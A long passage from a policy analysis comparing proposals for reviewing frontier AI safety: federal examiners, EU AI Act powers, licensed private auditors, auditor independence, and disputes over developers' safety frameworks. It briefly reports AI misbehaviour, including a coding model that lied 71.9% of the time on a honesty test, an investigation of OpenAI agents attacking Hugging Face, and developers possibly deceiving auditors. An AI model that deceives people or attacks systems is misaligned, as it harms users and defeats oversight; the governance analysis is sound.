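ARI closes part of this gap. Examiners would have to report any imminent risk of severe harm they saw, even if neither the plan nor the standards addressed it, and their report could support an emergency order. If the examiners and the developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, development or deployment would stop until they settled the dispute. Both provisions call for a judgement about a particular system. However, the emergency power puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas a regulator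 that licenses products usually makes the company prove its case before selling them.

The wording of the standards could further narrow the gap between checking compliance and judging the design. An examiner can use the plan and the records to check a standard that only requires a developer to have experts attack its safeguards. But if the standard requires the safeguards to survive 200 hours of skilled attack, the examiner has to start reviewing the design to find out whether this model's safeguards meet it.

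### Would approval shield the company?

The deeper the government's review, the more easily a company can defend itself by citing the government's approval. American law on medical devices has gone far in this direction. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let a patient sue over the design of a device that the Food and Drug Administration had cleared by a quick route, which mainly compared it with an older product. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the agency had put the device through its full safety review before approving it, and the court ruled that federal law blocked the patient's claims.

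The device makers had this protection because a clause in the device statute overrides state requirements. A year after *Riegel*, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the court allowed a suit against the maker of a drug that the same agency had approved, because the drug law had no equivalent clause. Congress can therefore require a thorough review without protecting developers from lawsuits, if it drafts the law carefully. ARI would have the law state explicitly that no examination result creates immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability. A jury might still be impressed to hear that federal examiners found nothing wrong, and a statute can do little about that.

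### Proposals that would examine the model

On 7 October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed barring developers from releasing a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met federal standards. Under her plan, set out in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write measurable standards for the most dangerous systems. Developers would have to give testers the access they need, and government and outside experts would keep testing afterwards, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

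Cantwell's proposal is closer to a design review than ARI's adequacy test is, because her auditors would examine the model itself. But the audit is tied to release, so a developer could use a dangerous model internally for months before the model had to pass. Cantwell also wants standards for development, but their effect before release would depend largely on how NIST enforced them.

Her party takes control of Congress in January 2027, though AP notes that President Trump has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry. Some critics would accept a federal law only if it replaced the state ones. Londono (2026) takes this position in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, and warns that a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. ARI would let a developer satisfy an equivalent or weaker state rule by meeting the federal one,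 but states could still demand more.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned American policy paper from November 2026, proposes giving NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies six months to publish a scale of AI hazard levels, with required safeguards for each. Developers would no longer decide for themselves how much protection a model needs. The scale would be based on the federal categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

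Federal examiners would then work inside the companies, with full access to facilities and models, and test whether each model's safeguards match its risk while the developer is still building it. This is effectively design review, though the paper does not call it that. An examiner could report that the safeguards were two levels too weak, but the paper does not explicitly give anyone the power to halt the release.

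An examiner with legal powers would not need the company's permission to get access, as assessors in OpenAI's voluntary programme do. In November 2026 the company announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised them "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, told reporters that none of the four groups can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

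A House bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would have the National Security Agency (NSA) evaluate a model's cyber and weapons capabilities before release. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but it could release the model if the government missed the deadline. This protects companies from endless delay, but it also means a dangerous model could be released because the agency was overworked.

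In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants ministers to decide what risks the country should accept and a new regulator to enforce those limits. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing and research body, would supply technical evidence. AISI now relies on developers' goodwill. Another parliamentary committee found that British regulators have no power to test a model before release or to block its release, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

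According to the Society for Computers & Law, the new regulator could require independent verification of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. The MPs also want independent scrutiny of developers' safety assessments before high-risk systems are deployed. Of the proposals here, theirs comes closest to a full design review with the power to act on the result.

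The MPs acknowledge two practical limits on British powers. American and Chinese firms build most of the leading models, so a British regulator could keep a model off the British market but could hardly pause its training in California. And once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy that a recall order doesn't reach, so any review of an open-weight model has to come before release.

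| | Who judges | Against what | When | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | Federal examiners | Federal minimum standards for plans | Continuously, including during internal use | A halt while a dispute over safeguards lasts, and emergency orders subject to a court |
| Cantwell | Independent auditors, alongside government and outside testers | NIST standards | Before release, with continuous testing | No release until the model passes its audit |
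| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal examiners inside the company | Hazard levels with required safeguards | While the developer builds the model | None stated |
| Gottheimer and Lawler | NSA | The agency's own evaluation of cyber and weapons risks | 30 to 60 days before release | Release generally depends on following the agency's recommendations, unless the government is late |
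| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | A new regulator, with independent verifiers | Limits on risk that ministers set | During training, testing and deployment | Pauses in training, bans on deployment, suspension of services |

### Keeping politics out of the verdict

A government that can stop a model can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes or help one it favours. Recent American practice makes this a practical concern. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for officials to see models before release, but the White House does not plan to publish its evaluation framework, according to Semafor's *View*. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes how the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*,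 a former White House adviser, who says he is not speaking for OpenAI, complains that the scheme has become a licensing system whose requirements nobody knows.

In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, which is supposed to be independent, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

De Mooy accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable in principle. She judges a review process by whether it has published thresholds, fixed timelines, clear outcomes and someone accountable for them. By those criteria, public standards and judicial review make ARI's scheme much safer than current American practice. The emergency order is still its weakness, because even a three-day halt could ruin a company's launch before a judge ruled.

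The British proposal deliberately gives politicians a large role. If acceptable risk depends on what the public will tolerate, elected ministers are the obvious people to decide it. But a minister who sets one limit for all companies has much less room for favouritism than one who rules on each company's model. The MPs' separate regulator would reduce favouritism only if ministers could not direct its decisions in individual cases.

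### The European Union's powers

The EU already has some of the powers that reformers elsewhere want. Its AI Act of 2024 places special duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Regardless of what developers commit to in their own plans, Article 55 requires them to evaluate these models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

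Developers can use the Code of Practice to show that they comply. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, its drafters call the Safety and Security chapter the best framework of its kind in the world, but admit to difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. A developer that signs must give its full safety plan to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of confirming the plan. It must also submit a report on each new model by the time the model reaches the market. In some cases, it can submit the report up to 15 business days later if it first files an interim report.

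In that report, the developer must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it has allowed, and describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This is close to a safety case, and none of the three American state laws requires as much. But the developer can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to agree.

The Code leaves much of the central judgement to developers. They promise safeguards that ensure the risks "stemming from the model are acceptable" (quoted in Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Treatment*, 2025). Each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, though the Code limits how it can define and justify them. METR (2025) published a sample plan drawn mainly from the Code's Safety and Security chapter and stated that it did not believe the plan reduced risks to acceptable levels.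 The sample includes placeholder sections and may not fully comply with the Code, so it is only weak evidence against the Code. Still, it suggests that a developer could produce most of the required paperwork without making its model safe enough.

The Commission can go further than the paperwork:

- Article 91 lets it demand documents and any further information it needs to assess compliance.
- Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, for instance after a warning from the EU's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code.
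- Article 93 lets it request stronger safeguards if the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Article 101 lets it fine a developer that breaks its duties, withholds information or access, or ignores a request for measures. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

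The Commission therefore does not formally approve or reject plans, but it can reach much the same result by finding that a plan fails to mitigate systemic risk as Article 55 requires. Article 92 allows it to review the design itself, though usually after release. The penalties can also be much larger than American ones. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined $600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. The Commission may have no power over a model that a developer only uses internally and never places on the European market.

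Signing the Code gives a developer some protection. The Commission and the member states judged the Code as a whole to be adequate in August 2025, and the Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow it. Everyday supervision of signatories may therefore look more like checking compliance with a text that public authorities have approved. A developer that doesn't sign has to show that its own methods are adequate, and the Commission assesses them individually.

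The Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers over these models only since 2 August 2026. How far it can overrule a developer's view of acceptable risk may depend on the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase any fine the Commission imposes.

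## The case for licensed private reviewers working to state standards

Other reformers would have the government decide how safe an AI system has to be, and have government-licensed private bodies turn that standard into tests and carry out the review. Supporters hope this would leave decisions about acceptable risk to the government while drawing on the skill and speed of specialists it might struggle to hire. The main worry is that reviewers paid by developers will go easy on them.

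### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed this arrangement in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argued that legislators and officials know too little about AI to write good detailed rules, while self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to voters. In their scheme, the government sets the result it wants and licenses private regulators that can achieve it. Each AI company must hire one of these regulators but can choose which, so the regulators compete to find cheaper and better ways of reaching the government's target.

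They might also compete by being lenient. To prevent this, the government watches the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients miss the target. That works well for common harms. Suppose a state allows delivery drones one crash per 100,000 flights. If one regulator's clients crash 40 times in 2 million flights, twice the permitted rate, the state has good grounds to act.

Catastrophes are too rare for the government to judge reviewers of frontier models by how often the models they approve cause one. It has to check the reviewers' work directly, so it still needs some of the expertise it hoped to get from private reviewers.

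The state also has to watch how reviewers turn its standard into tests. Suppose the standard requires extra safeguards for any model that gives a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, and three licensed reviewers all set the threshold at 50% on the same set of questions. The first tests the model as released, the second tests a version trained not to refuse, and the third also gives that version search and laboratory software. The invented model from earlier would score 42%, 57% and 68%. All three reviewers are applying the state's standard, but a developer that can choose among them has a reason to hire the first, whose result would not require the extra safeguards.

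Private reviewers would then make many of the judgements about whether a safety plan is adequate, which is why ARI would let licensed verifiers check only compliance. A state could approve the tests as well as the standard, but it would lose some of the speed that made private reviewers attractive.

### What California has enacted

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. Under the first (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), California's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing assessment methods. Applicants must submit their planned benchmarks and methods, which gives the agency a chance to spot a weak test. The agency must also set up procedures for suspending or removing a reviewer, for example over a conflict of interest or a lapse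 in cybersecurity.

S.B. 813 gave the agency until January 2028 to publish its criteria, but an executive order of 18 September moved the deadline to 1 May 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

Under the law, developers can choose whether to hire one of these reviewers, and the state does not have to write a safety standard for models. The agency sets criteria for the reviewers, and working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies help it identify suitable standards.

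A June draft would have gone much further by creating a commission to write standards for judging whether a developer's precautions were adequate and whether a system's level of risk was appropriate, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Those standards would have supported both adequacy review and design review, but legislators removed them before the final vote.

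A favourable finding carries limited legal weight. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An early version of the bill, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have protected developers more by having courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise.

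Without that presumption, a carelessly issued certificate is less likely to defeat a victim's claim, but developers have less reason to volunteer for an audit. A company with doubts about its model may even have reason to avoid one, since a victim's lawyers could use any warning the company ignored against it.

The second law applies to anyone who audits the internal controls a company needs to comply with California's AI laws. These auditors must register with the state from January 2029, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They may not audit their own work or take a job that would impair their independence. In each report, they must describe the audit's limitations and, where the company's internal safety standards fall within the audit's scope, say whether the company followed them. But they deliver the report to the company, and neither law requires anyone to send it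 to the state. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the register and refer it to the Attorney General.

California has therefore regulated the auditors without requiring the audits, whereas Illinois has required an audit of compliance.

### What the state's advisers want next

The Government Operations Agency's report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, published in November, would make review compulsory. Hadfield was one of four outside experts who advised on it, which helps explain why it resembles her earlier proposal.

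The state would set baseline standards, and developers would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). A reviewer could then find a problem during internal use, months before release. Licensed reviewers would turn the standards into testing procedures and carry out continuing assessments. They would have sufficient access to the models and give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

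That last change would give the state much more to act on. Under the two laws signed in September, a reviewer could discover a dangerous flaw and report it only to the company paying for the review. Officials would read the same finding under the recommendations, and it could help them justify an emergency shutdown.

Officials could issue an order only if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control of the model. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what had happened and update its safety guidance.

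The report is more tentative about independence. According to CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom that covers Californian politics, it recommends that the state license reviewers and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise. But it recommends only that the state "consider" assigning reviewers to developers. It also proposes a surcharge on the fees that developers pay their auditors, to fund a public computing service. Developers would therefore still pay for their own reviews, even if the state chose the reviewer.

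None of this is binding. Legislators cannot propose bills to enact it until they return to Sacramento on 7 December 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but he did not mention licensed reviewers in his statement.

Compulsory review would also have a drawback. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that companies tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law. Assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes, he says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). This is a stronger objection to a test that never changes than to compulsory review itself, because the developers that most need outside scrutiny are unlikely to volunteer for it.

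### Anthropic's federal version

Anthropic's draft federal bill would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and let independent evaluators routinely review the models, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The company says the bill represents a policy framework that it published in June 2026.

Under that framework, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length, evaluators would get an unredacted copy of the developer's latest risk report and access to its most capable models. They would then publish their own review, including any disagreement with the developer's risk estimate. They would have to protect confidential information, but the developer generally could not stop them from publishing their concerns.

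This is a strong right to criticise, but the evaluator would be giving its own opinion of the risks, and the framework does not ask the government to set an acceptable level of risk first. A critical review would not stop a release on its own, because the government would still have to persuade a judge to block it.

| | California's two laws | California's recommendations | Anthropic's framework and draft bill |
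|---|---|---|---|
| Must frontier developers undergo review? | No | Yes, during training, development and deployment | Yes, regularly |
| What does the reviewer measure against? | Recognised standards, where they exist | State baseline standards | The evaluator's own assessment of listed risks |
| Who chooses the reviewer? | The developer | Possibly the state | The developer |
| Who receives the findings? | The developer | The state, without redactions | The public, apart from confidential details |
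| What could follow a bad finding? | Evidence in a lawsuit | State action, including an emergency shutdown | A federal request for a court to block the release |

### How much a review can establish

A licence indicates that a reviewer is qualified, but the public also needs to know how much the reviewer saw. A two-week test of one chatbot and a year-long inspection of the whole company could both end in a report by a licensed body. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such reviews.

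| Level | How much the reviewer takes on trust | What the reviewer can conclude | Is it possible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly whether a particular system has certain properties | Yes, this is the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Sees more confidential material and relies less on the company's statements | How serious the risks are across the company as well as in one system | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
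| AAL-3 | Takes fewer of the company's claims for granted | A firmer judgement of the company's systems and processes | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Takes the least on trust | That the company has not deceived the reviewer about anything significant | Not yet |

In the invented case, an AAL-1 reviewer could repeat the biology test but might have to trust the developer's word that she was testing the model it planned to release. At AAL-2 she might see training records and interview staff, which would make a substitution harder to hide, but she could rule one out only at AAL-4.

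Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have some interest in promoting audits. This makes their admission that the two highest levels are not yet feasible more believable. A legislature that requires independent review today can get a better-informed opinion than the public has now, but no guarantee against a developer determined to cheat.

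The paper also recommends that findings expire when their assumptions no longer hold. An update to a model can make a report misleading within days, so a developer should not be able to keep advertising an outdated result. Brundage and colleagues want automated monitoring of the parts that change quickly, new reviews after releases or serious incidents, and periodic reviews of things that change more slowly, such as governance.

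### The reviewer's next contract

Reviewers need developers for access as well as income. CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who wrote the registration law, has heard the same from evaluators. One worry they describe is "we want them to let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio.

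Both statements describe pressure, but neither identifies a finding that a reviewer softened. Such cases would be hard to detect, because an evaluator who drops a criticism has little reason to publicise it. Saurous's testimony is more persuasive because he was describing a weakness in his own field to the people who might regulate it.

The cost of an investigation can make a reviewer more dependent on the developer. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face using credits that OpenAI paid for. According to the headline, the cost was $400,000 in tokens, the units of text by which developers bill for model use. The payment does not show that OpenAI influenced the result, but a small nonprofit might be unable to investigate if the company under investigation refused to pay such a bill.

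California's laws address the most blatant conflicts of interest. A designated reviewer may charge the developer a reasonable market rate, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The developer therefore cannot pay a bonus for a favourable report, but it can still give next year's contract to another reviewer if it dislikes the report.

The rules on changing jobs have a similar gap. An auditing firm may not assign anyone to a review who held a relevant job at the developer in the previous 12 months. An auditor may not seek or accept a job with the developer while working on the audit, but could apply the day after finishing. An earlier draft of the registration law would have made auditors wait a year. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods in both directions.

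Even honest reviewers can produce a biased result if the developer chooses among them. Suppose each reviewer has a 40% chance of wrongly passing a borderline dangerous model, and their mistakes are independent. If the state assigns one reviewer, the model has a 40% chance of passing. If the developer can privately consult three and publish only the most favorable report, the chance that at least one passes the model is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. With five reviewers, it is 92%.

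Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares letting developers choose their own reviewers to the bond market before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. Requiring developers to disclose every review they commission would make such shopping harder to hide, and assigning reviewers to them would prevent it.

### Assignment and pooled fees

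Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pay into a shared fund that would pay the evaluators. Anthropic has endorsed the idea, according to Jefferson Public Radio. An evaluator would no longer lose income by upsetting one developer, though the fund's managers would need to be independent of the companies that finance it.

An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat offers some evidence for combining such a fund with assignment. Industrial plants there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year trial of a different system. For one group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements.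 In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the trial cannot show whether assignment or pooled fees would have worked alone. The repeat measurements may have mattered a great deal, and they were possible because instruments can measure smoke. Two competent reviewers may disagree about whether an AI developer's safeguard would stop a skilled attacker, and no instrument can settle the disagreement. A state could still have a second team repeat some tests, which would expose a reviewer who had skipped them or recorded the wrong score.

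Letting the state assign reviewers also gives it more influence. A government that wanted to punish a company could send it the harshest reviewer on the list. Drawing a name at random from the qualified reviewers, as in Gujarat, would protect developers from this and the public from favouritism.

Assigned reviewers would still need guaranteed access, since a developer that cannot choose its reviewer might show that reviewer less. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have signed a letter urging developers to admit several evaluation groups and give each one the same access as the company's safety staff and full editorial control over its own findings. If evaluators had a legal right to that access, they would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

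### Rotation, revenue caps and liability

Financial auditing offers a weaker remedy for cases where developers continue to choose and pay their reviewers. American law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step down after five years, so that the partner does not become too close to the company. Five years is too long for frontier AI, where the first safety plan dates from 2023. Changing reviewers every year would suit the field's pace better, but each new reviewer would spend part of that year learning how the developer's systems work.

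A revenue cap limits the share of its revenue a reviewer can earn from any one client. EU rules require an auditor to discuss the threat to its independence with a client that has provided more than 15% of its fees for three years running. The frontier AI market may be too small for a strict cap. A reviewer with five equal clients and no other business earns 20% from each, and it would need seven to fall below 15%. Large accounting firms could meet the limit easily because most of their income comes from elsewhere, but they may know less about AI than the specialists the cap would exclude.

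Legislators could also make reviewers liable for careless work, so that they would have something to lose by passing a bad model. But a small firm could pay for even less of the damage from a catastrophe than a developer could, and the risk of bankruptcy might drive good reviewers out of the field. Brundage and colleagues suggest limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices.

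They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that inspects accounting firms. The government would have the final say over its standards, and it could revoke a reviewer's accreditation. Unlike a lawsuit, such a body could penalise a careless review before anyone was hurt. But its inspectors would need to know enough about AI to recognise a careless review, so the government would have to find people with the scarce skills it had hoped to leave to private reviewers.

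## How much developers' own plans demand, and what checking them has caught

People who disagree about government review disagree first about the developers' plans. Checking compliance does much to protect the public if a plan is demanding and stays in force when it becomes inconvenient. But if the plan is vague, or the developer recently rewrote it, an equally careful check tells a reviewer very little about safety.

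### Twelve plans and 65 criteria

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve developers' plans on 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). For each of the 780 scores, the paper quotes the relevant passage, explains the reasoning and suggests an improvement, so a company that thinks a score unfair can look up the reason for it.

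The criteria come from practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. An ideal plan under this scheme starts with a risk tolerance, the most risk the developer will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. Suppose a developer will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model contributes to an attack killing more than 1,000 people. It studies how such an attack might happen and concludes that a model scoring above 50% on a biology test would exceed the limit, unless the model's safeguards could withstand 200 hours of skilled attempts to break them. Outsiders need the stated tolerance to check why the plan uses 50% and 200 hours rather than, say, 70% and 20 hours.

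All twelve developers scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%.

| Area | Median score | Score for copying the best practice of every rival |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides, and who checks them) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (the safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification (finding the risks) | 16% | 47% |
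| Analysis and evaluation (measuring the risks and setting limits) | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The right-hand column gives the score a company would get if it adopted the best commitment any developer has made on each criterion. That score is three times the median. The room for improvement is largest in governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance from older industries, whereas risk analysis for AI may need methods that researchers are still developing. A regulator could therefore require an internal auditor now, but the science might not yet support requiring a well-founded risk tolerance.

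Most plans scored near zero on looking for risks not yet identified. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero. Safeguards against loss of control were also badly underdeveloped. Developers typically described open research directions instead of measures they would take.

Most of the plans qualify major steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate." Several measure risk relative to competitors. If each of three companies promises only to be no riskier than the other two, one can relax its safeguards, the others may then do the same, and a compliance reviewer would have to pass all three.

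### What a low score means

The study scored documents, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't show how safe the company is compared with a nuclear plant. A company may do less than it promises, or it may do more, especially if it fears fines for broken promises. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that scoring involved subjective judgement. The benchmark is partly their own, because they took it from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study.

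The comparison with other industries is also a little unfair because the field is so young. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural, since nuclear power and aviation have had decades to develop their practices. But those industries improved largely by learning from accidents, and some AI accidents could be irreversible. A developer that expects its next model to be able to help someone build a weapon can't keep using the field's youth as an excuse.

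For compliance review, the plans' vague wording matters more than their total scores. A stricter or more lenient grader might move the median by ten points, but no grader could tell whether a company had paused "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues conclude that the plans may work better for helping a company manage its own risks than for helping outsiders hold it to account.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which noted the lack of numerical risk limits, also found that external assessments of compliance remain limited, according to Brittney Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and campaigns for stronger ones. Much of what the public knows about possible breaches comes from groups like hers.

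### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The scores are already dated. Anthropic replaced its plan, which had scored highest, within three months of the study, and OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework by August 2026.

Anthropic's plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to consist of "if-then" commitments to put a given safeguard in place or pause if a model reached a given level of dangerous ability. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports, according to the company's page *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It dropped the commitment to pause whenever safeguards fell short. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

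Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. A strict plan can therefore make the measurements worse. Suppose the threshold on a hazard test is 50%, and a model scores anywhere from 47% to 53% depending on how staff mark a few ambiguous answers. If a score of 51% would halt the company's main product while its rivals carried on, the staff would know this and might feel pressure to mark the model below the threshold.

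Anthropic relieved the pressure by weakening the consequences of a bad test result, though it could instead have kept them and had someone outside the company grade the test. Outside grading would not have answered the other objection, from Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, who told *TIME* magazine that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". A legal minimum for every developer would largely meet that objection, at least among companies the law can reach, so Kaplan's reason for weakening the plan is also a decent argument for adequacy review.

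Gallagher considers the rewrite predictable. She cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who argued in July 2024 that companies would drop such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors funding billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate promises that cut into returns.

Gallagher also objects to the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published shortly before S.B. 53 took effect to satisfy the new law. By her account, it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The detailed promises stay in the voluntary policy, so an auditor who checked only the legal document would probably pass the company. She also says Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to comply with, but she offers no direct evidence of that motive. California's list of required topics could explain why a company would write a separate document, but not why the company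 would promise less in it.

A change like this can turn a breach into compliance even if the model stays the same. Suppose that on 20 February an Anthropic model had crossed a threshold before its safeguards were ready, and the company had carried on anyway. A reviewer applying the old policy would have reported a serious violation. Five days later, the same conduct would have been within the rules if a rival was close behind.

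Anthropic's staff explained their changes, but Stelling and colleagues found that other revisions had weakened commitments without clear justification. They also found that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat from earlier commitments. The Future of Life Institute, which assesses nine leading developers twice a year, has warned that many of them are quietly walking back their commitments, according to the Californian broadcaster KQED.

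### Was Deep Think a new model?

Even an unchanged plan can be hard to apply. On 12 February 2026, Google released an upgrade to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult reasoning problems. The upgrade scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its plan, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any.

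A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model still applied. When the group asked again, Google added that its further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, a public summary of a model's abilities and tests. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model, and that people spent seven days using a frontier model Google hadn't announced. The timing fits her theory, but a model can also score higher when it gets more time to think.

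The rise of 53 points looks like a material increase in performance, even if Deep Think was the old model thinking for longer and Google could say it hadn't updated the model at all. Someone planning an attack would hardly care whether the extra help came from new weights or longer thinking. If Google did run further evaluations before launch, it may have kept its promise, since the words Gallagher quotes call for evaluations and don't mention publishing them.

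A compliance reviewer with access to Google's records could settle part of this in a day by checking which model Deep Think used and when the company ran its tests. She would still have to decide what "material" means. ARC-AGI-2 doesn't measure danger, so she might reasonably question whether a better score on its puzzles should count.

A number would be clearer than "material", but a company can still dispute whether it applies, as xAI did. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on the MASK test. One week later, it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9% of the time. The company argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it acts as an agent, as coding models often do. The plan needed to specify which models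 the rule covered as well as how often they could lie. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which lied 49% of the time, one point below the limit. S.B. 53 wasn't yet in force when the coding model came out, so the company faced no fine under it.

The law did apply by the time OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI classified as High in cybersecurity, and critics said that OpenAI's plan therefore required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. It admits that it has no robust test for that ability, so on its reading the safeguards might never become compulsory.

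Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that a watchdog had accused OpenAI of violating S.B. 53, and that the company said it was "confident in our compliance". Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, read OpenAI's plan and found nothing ambiguous in it. But Gallagher points out that no independent party was responsible for settling the dispute before the model's release.

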